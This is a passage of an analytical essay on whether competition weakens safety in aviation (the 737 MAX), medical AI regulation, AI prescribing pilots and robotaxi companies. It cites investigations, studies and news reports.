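Two crashes showed how competition could weaken safety despite these checks. In 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, an update of its A320 airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. When American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, prepared to order it the following year, Boeing set aside the idea of an entirely new aircraft and put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

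The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. In some manoeuvres, this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Airlines could then move their pilots to the new aircraft without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

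MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down when it didn't need to. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

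The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo (quoted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). This pressure led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The other main factors were faulty design assumptions, a "culture of concealment", conflicts of interest in certification and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it lacked formal bipartisan backing, but much of its evidence came from Boeing's own records.

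The conflicts of interest arose from delegated certification. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf, because it could not check every detail of a modern airliner itself. The practice is nearly universal in the industry. Those employees know the aircraft well, but their employer loses money if they slow the programme down. Their position is similar to that of the vehicle emissions inspectors who passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. In some cases, FAA managers also sided with Boeing against the recommendations of the agency's own specialists. MCAS received less scrutiny because Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical.

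Competitive pressure from Airbus affected decisions that the rules left to Boeing, such as how to classify a new function and what to tell the FAA about it. No rule allowed Boeing to do less because Airbus had moved first. Aviation has no counterpart to the competitor clauses in some AI companies' safety policies, which tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time they indicate a problem, and lets pilots overpower it. Pilots now need simulator training before they fly the MAX.

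Congress changed the certification system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work. The FAA also may not delegate the safety review of a critical new feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Production problems continued, however. In January 2024, a panel that Boeing had refitted without its retaining bolts blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA then capped Boeing's monthly production of the MAX, which directly limited its ability to compete.

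Whether a potential loss deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks an accident is. In the two-developer example, the loss needed to deter a developer rises from 300 to 3,000 if it believes the chance of an accident is 1% instead of 10%. The losses from the crashes were large enough that, in theory, they should have deterred Boeing, but its optimistic assumption about pilots made an accident look much less likely than it was. Schedule pressure gave the company little reason to question that assumption.

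### Airlines with little money

Manufacturers design aircraft, but airlines maintain them and train the crews, and financial pressure may affect that work too. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that those with lower profits had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller carriers. A struggling airline may lack money for maintenance and training. It may also have less to lose from an accident if already near bankruptcy. Either explanation could apply more strongly to small airlines, which tend to have fewer reserves, but the correlation doesn't show which is right.

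In 1978, the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, which let them compete much more freely, but kept the FAA's safety rules in place. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety afterwards, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved compared with the earlier trend. This fits Askell and colleagues' argument that regulation helps to set a minimum level of safety, but financially weak airlines could still be more dangerous than strong ones.

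*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes a later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, which examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit goals, and each 10% gap between results and goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen did not think that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a goal.

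Rose and Madsen could both be right because they measured different things. Rose compared how profitable airlines were, while Madsen compared each airline's results with its own goal, and an airline with low profits may also have a modest goal that is almost within reach. The MAX case resembles Madsen's result because Boeing was behind on fuel efficiency but close enough to recover lost sales if it moved quickly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the runner-up takes the most risk when the leader is only slightly ahead.

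### How far Hunt's finding reaches

The 737 MAX crashes do not contradict Hunt's finding about AI, because MCAS was conventional software and the companies he studied were keeping machine learning out of flight control. The case also falls short of a full race to the bottom, which would require Airbus to have lowered its own safety effort in response. The crashes provide no evidence that it did.

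The 737 MAX crashes weaken Gupta's broader claim, drawn from the report, that there is little evidence competitive pressure will overwhelm safety when the industry adopts automation. MCAS was automation, and competition shaped both the design and the schedule. Gupta rightly cites them to show how severe the consequences of a mistake are, but the prospect of those consequences did not prevent the crashes.

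Approval before sale protected passengers only as far as the FAA understood what it was approving. Boeing benefited from making a new function look like a minor change to a familiar aircraft. But regulators have so far recognised neural networks as new and asked for extra evidence.

That could change as the technology becomes familiar, because developers will still have a reason to place their systems in the least demanding category. Collins's altitude tool qualifies for level D because its advice has no effect unless a pilot acts on it. MCAS moved the aircraft by itself, and its safety case depended on pilots stepping in. EASA warns that pilots may trust AI too much and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. If regulators accept a developer's assumptions about how pilots will respond to an AI system, they could repeat the mistake that let MCAS through.

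## Medical AI: cleared devices, new drugs and uncleared chatbots

In medicine, competition puts different pressure on safety depending on how a product reaches patients. A company that wants to sell AI software for reading X-rays in the United States usually has to show that the software resembles a product already on sale, which is the main route to market for medical devices there. Boeing gained from a similar comparison by making a new function look like a small change to an aircraft that regulators already knew. A company with a new drug has to test it on patients in several rounds of trials. A company whose general-purpose chatbot answers questions about symptoms and doses may need no permission.

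### Clearance by similarity

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, known as the predicate. The maker does not have to run a prospective study, which enrolls patients and tracks what happens to them. Most of the clinical studies that makers report use existing records.

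A new kind of device with no suitable predicate takes a harder route, De Novo, in which the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later companies can use it as their predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how this lets gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next. If device A enters the market with little clinical testing, device B can enter by resembling A, and device C by resembling B, without anyone having shown that any of them helps patients. It reports that researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 cleared AI devices for their effect on patients' outcomes. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices.

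*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for half the AI devices it examined. For another quarter, makers said they had done none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials, and less than a third reported results separately for men and women.

This procedure rewards speed because a careful company gets the same clearance as a hasty one. A maker that pays for a year-long clinical trial may then find that hospitals already use a rival's software. Hospitals could reward the careful maker if they could tell the two products apart, but for many devices the public record doesn't show whether anyone ran a clinical study. For a truly new kind of device, companies instead have a reason to wait, because the pioneer pays for the evidence and its rivals can build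 on it, much as other aviation companies stand to benefit from the work on PilotEye.

### What recalls can and cannot show

If clearance lets weak products through, some should fail soon afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such failures by matching 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. A recall can be a withdrawal from the market or a correction, such as a software fix.

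Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those tested on past records or in prospective trials. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, they estimated that a lack of validation multiplied the odds of a recall by 2.8.

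The type of company mattered even more. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and almost 99% of the recalled units. They had about one recall for every three devices, compared with one for every thirty from other makers. The adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies, although the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6. Clinical validation was lacking for 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones.

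Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch faster, and they call for further study. That would fit the race-to-the-bottom model, but the study did not measure competition, investor pressure or launch schedules. Public companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units, which makes faults more likely to be found, or because they monitor their products more closely. The analysis did not adjust for sales or for whether a device included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues also counted each combination of recall number and device separately, so one underlying fault could appear several times. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

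A later study weakens the link between validation and recalls but does not remove it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. They also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, which suggests that hardware explains part of the earlier pattern.

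Once Ren and colleagues accounted for such differences, the gap narrowed. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures is several times larger than the difference between them. However, their model also adjusted for safety problems reported after sale, which would hide some of the effect of poor testing if poor testing causes those problems.

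Together, the two studies give a reason to want more testing before sale. They don't show whether companies skipped it because of their rivals.

### Drugs that AI helps to design

Drug companies cannot get ahead of competitors by skipping clinical trials, because regulators will not approve a new drug without them. AI can shorten the work before the trials. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. It then used generative AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks the protein.

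In an early (Phase 2a) trial, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo. After 12 weeks, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior (2026). The researchers called for larger and longer trials.

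Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received the drug in its Phase 3 trial. The company describes this as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered and designed with generative AI. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Neither patients nor their doctors will know who is taking a placebo. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well.

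Being first does not shorten those 52 weeks, and a rival that started a year later would face the same kind of requirement. Insilico still gains from speed. In the first half of 2026, it reported revenue of about $106 million, driven by licensing and research deals with companies such as Eli Lilly and Takeda. Competition therefore rewards a company for finding promising molecules quickly, but its partners can sell those molecules as medicines only if the trials succeed, so they have their own reason to check the evidence.

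Some people who might benefit from rentosertib will get worse before regulators reach a decision, because existing drugs can slow this disease but usually do not stop it. However, a 12-week result from 71 people could easily overstate the drug's benefit, and the trial was too short to reveal harms that appear only after many months of treatment.

### Software that needs no clearance

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that helps health professionals make decisions is exempt from FDA review if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information. It must also support a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and let that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

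The FDA's interpretation of these criteria determines which developers can enter the market without review. Its 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the law and held back useful tools.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on the data and documents that makers of AI devices should submit. A year later, under a new administration that wanted less regulation, it relaxed its position on decision-support software. The main change, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, such as one specific drug for a patient's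 symptoms, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers make the first judgment about what qualifies.

The FDA also removed a passage that treated automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a factor under the third criterion, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. On the same day, it withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Akin Gump, *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026). It made the changes without asking for public comment.

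The law firm Covington does not see a fundamental shift. The exemption still excludes software for urgent decisions and software that analyses images, which accounts for most of today's AI devices. But developers have a reason to design products that qualify for the exemption. A program that reads an X-ray needs clearance, but one that suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings may not, even though a wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally in both cases. Aircraft suppliers have a similar reason to keep neural networks in the least critical software category.

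The exemption assumes that doctors will check the software's recommendations. That assumption is less reliable when a busy doctor sees one answer instead of several, so the new policy makes automation bias a bigger concern while the FDA is giving it less attention.

### Chatbots that answer health questions

The January 2026 guidance covers software for professionals. Covington notes that the FDA announced no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for the public. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page states only that existing policies still apply to software for patients that meets the legal definition of a device.

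That definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do. OpenAI states in its terms of use that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. A company spokesperson acknowledged that people use it for health information anyway and said OpenAI works to make those answers reliable. The remarks followed a lawsuit in San Francisco, which the news site Lebanon24 (2026) reported, citing Newsweek. The plaintiff, David Rosenthal, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and encouraged him to stop taking a prescribed mood stabiliser, and that he was later committed to hospital. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The court has not yet ruled on his claims.

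A company that builds a chatbot specifically to diagnose illness may need to collect evidence for the FDA, which would delay its launch and raise its costs. Meanwhile, its customers can already ask a general chatbot the same questions. The company can avoid the delay by marketing its product as general information, though the product's advice may stay the same. The competitive pressure comes from general chatbots that are not subject to the same rule, so raising the standard for medical devices alone would increase that pressure.

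In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also suggested assessing chatbots over realistic conversations, since an exchange can begin with general information and end with instructions.

Until the FDA acts, patients depend mainly on courts and state authorities to respond after something goes wrong. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes as the first action of its kind. Families have also sued over chatbots and self-harm. But Kaicheng Yang, who has studied AI health advice, says chatbots can give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and he and his fellow researchers argue that a lack of transparency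 makes such cases hard to investigate. If victims cannot prove what caused the harm, liability puts little pressure on the developer.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a different approach, suspending a rule for one company and observing the results. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with the relevant licensing agency to relax a state requirement for up to a year, with two possible extensions.

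The first medical pilot allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it is issued. In the third, a doctor reviews only a random sample. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

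In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It also had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system.

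On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health went further and began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces, and the AI grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, review those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and later check at least 10% once a month. The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicines, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as people and that he did not think it could.

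This design rewards companies for being careful. Doctors' reviews are expensive, so a company has a financial reason to reach the next stage. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its AI must first agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a rule that should have stopped a prescription. Full review resumes after a severe reaction. The company must also carry insurance or set aside its own funds for harm caused by the AI, which partly addresses the problem that a small company can lose only what it owns.

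The tests are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance among the first 500. The tests also check whether the AI agrees with doctors, which doesn't show whether patients recover. Both weaknesses matter less for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dry skin, than for the more powerful drugs that companies may want to add later. Nolla is already exploring birth control, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

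Utah has tightened its requirements since the first pilot began. Doctronic needed 250 renewals in total to leave the first phase, but now needs 250 for each group of drugs. The state has also removed two drugs from its list. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Other states could still compete by offering easier terms, as William Cary accused states of doing in corporate law. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have similar programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would let AI developers seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. Utah's agreements do not override the FDA's authority over devices.

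### Does strict approval protect incumbents?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, warned the FDA that a badly designed framework for medical AI could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and hand American leadership to foreign competitors. It added that rules could err "in either direction", so it was not arguing against regulation as such.

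Strict approval can also protect established companies. A clinical trial costs about as much for a start-up as for a large manufacturer, but the manufacturer can spread the cost over more sales and stay in business while it waits for approval. Rules meant to stop companies from competing by cutting safety might therefore reduce the number of competitors, raise prices and lengthen waits to see a doctor.

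The recall data conflict with one part of this argument, because among recalled devices, those from private companies were the most likely to have had clinical validation. If that holds for devices in general, a testing requirement would create the most extra work for public companies, and private companies that already test would lose less ground to rivals that don't. Many private companies may still be unable to afford a full prospective trial, which is much more demanding than a check against old records.

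The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices that use generative AI before they are sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Its August discussion paper also includes a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper is not yet policy, and the agency has received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

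Monitoring after sale works only if someone acts on the problems it finds. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the data ended, and 20 had been open for more than three years. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, was quoted in Optometry Times (2025) proposing a stricter version of the compromise, in which the FDA would either require proper human studies first or grant approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works.

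Expiring approvals would let a small company start selling before paying for a large trial, and would stop a company from keeping an early lead without ever producing the evidence. But they would also require the FDA to withdraw products that hospitals already relied on in their daily work, which would be hardest with the most popular ones.

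## Self-driving cars: one product, four strategies

In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without federal approval, which it could not do with a new airliner or drug. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all tried to build a driverless car that could carry paying passengers, and they worked under broadly the same federal rules. By late 2026, Uber and Cruise had given up, Waymo led the market and Tesla was growing quickly.

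### Federal standards, state permits and crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for parts such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, as Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* explains. No federal standard covers how well software drives. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it can investigate and press for a recall, which for a driverless car often means a software update.

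In July 2026, NHTSA announced funding for a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). A month earlier, it had withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

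States decide who may operate on their roads, and their rules differ widely. In 2018, Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and another from its Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The federal government has asked Congress for power to override some state laws through a voluntary pilot programme.

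NHTSA gets much of its information from crash reports, which it has required since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes in which an automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off.

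The earlier version allowed only one day for most of these crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the shorter deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days. The 2025 changes also removed the requirement to report some minor crashes, such as those in which another car bumps a driverless one and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

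Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The order does not require companies to report miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

### Uber: fewer people in more cars

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software never predicted her path. Uber also had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although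 its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered such pedestrians.

The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not to make it less severe. The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

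Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber turned this off during tests because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber later fixed the interference by changing the frequency of its radars, so with more engineering work it could probably have kept Volvo's system on from the start.

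In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and record events. Uber had cameras to check whether operators were paying attention but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and said that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's weak oversight had contributed. Uber did not tell investigators that rivals had influenced its staffing decision, but the company had started years after Waymo and needed test miles to catch up.

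Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. In late 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora. In October 2023, Uber began offering rides in Waymo's driverless cars through its app, starting in Phoenix.

### Cruise: what the company did not tell regulators

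Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. The car's sensors failed to locate her properly, so it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. She suffered serious injuries.

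Cruise concentrated on showing that a human driver had caused the first collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later interviewed 88 employees and contractors at Cruise's request. According to Cruise, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a full video for officials the day after the crash but had not told them about the dragging. Some attempts to show the video failed because of technical problems.

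Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead officials at those meetings, but called the loss of its permit a "self-inflicted wound", according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service in other states too. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty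 and, as CarPro reports, required a plan to improve the company's crash reporting.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Waymo: a good average and unusual mistakes

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In new areas, the company runs closed-course trials, then tests in phases on public roads. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

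In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims.

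Waymo staff worked on both studies, but the insurance study used claims instead of the company's judgment of what counted as a crash. Neither provides much evidence about deaths, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Both cover a period before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. A Los Angeles Times analysis, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

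Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that few human drivers would. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some passed stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 after some drove into closed ramps and construction zones. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. A recall fixes a fault in every car at once, but the fault can affect the whole fleet until someone finds it.

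The repairs have not always worked. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 because of the construction-zone problem and resumed them in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt.

California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets and filed two more recalls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

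### Tesla: starting with the cars people own

Tesla began by selling driver-assistance software to car owners, who must supervise it. Its system uses cameras and neural networks but no lidar, which lowers the cost of each car. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating the software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. That year, chief executive Elon Musk said the service would be available to half the US population by the start of 2026. Tesla began counting miles without a monitor in January 2026 and had reached about 380,000 by July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By October 18 the total was 3.1 million, so Tesla had driven nearly nine-tenths of those miles in about three months.

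Tesla still has a human driver in every car in California, and the state treats its rides as an ordinary chauffeur service, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). So Tesla's use of human monitors depends partly on where it operates.

Tesla reported in October that its unsupervised cars had caused no injuries. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have caused over the same distance. If Tesla's cars were exactly as safe as those drivers, and crashes happened independently, the chance of seeing none would be as follows:

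| Type of crash | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The pedestrian result means very little so far. The injury result would be strong evidence if Tesla counted injuries the same way on both sides of the comparison. Tesla counts injuries only when its car made the first contact, so it excluded a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's 2025 comparison counted crashes regardless of fault, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

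AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) points out that Tesla's total also leaves out miles with monitors on board and test cars with human drivers. NHTSA's data contain 43 crash reports for the robotaxi service. None of the crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Tesla's human-supervised test cars had four more crashes in September, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld its written accounts of all four as confidential.

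In September 2026 Tesla introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A car that doesn't meet federal standards needs an exemption, which can cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox applied for one, and in July it received the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi, on conditions that let NHTSA control how its operations expand. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets the standards.

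NHTSA began auditing that decision the day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the car doesn't comply under any reasonable reading of the rules. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, Zoox will face a cap and extra oversight that Tesla avoided by not asking for an exemption.

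By November 17, Tesla had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas and Waymo had registered 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars may not be carrying passengers. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month.

### Did carelessness decide who survived?

Uber and Cruise made serious safety mistakes and later left the market, but customers had little to do with their exits. Uber was still testing its cars, and California stopped Cruise's service before passengers had time to switch to a safer competitor. The exits are therefore weak evidence that the market rewards safety.

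Fines also had little effect, since Cruise's $2 million in federal penalties came to less than 0.02% of what GM had spent on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver while Waymo continued to do so in the same city. In the two-developer example, the main penalty for an accident would therefore be losing permission to operate. A state can impose that penalty within weeks, without waiting for a victim to win a lawsuit.

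Funding also affected which companies stayed in the business. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no accident comparable to Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to fund a business whose profits were so distant. Uber sold its self-driving unit during the pandemic, when the company was losing billions of dollars a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has kept backing Waymo through repeated recalls and pauses.

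However, a rich parent company does not guarantee a developer's survival. GM could have afforded to keep Cruise, and Ford and Volkswagen to keep Argo. Each had to decide whether future profits justified further spending, and Cruise's suspension made its expected profits smaller and more distant. Carelessness therefore probably contributed to Cruise's closure, but GM might have closed it anyway. Uber's case is less clear, because almost three years passed between the crash and the sale of its self-driving unit.

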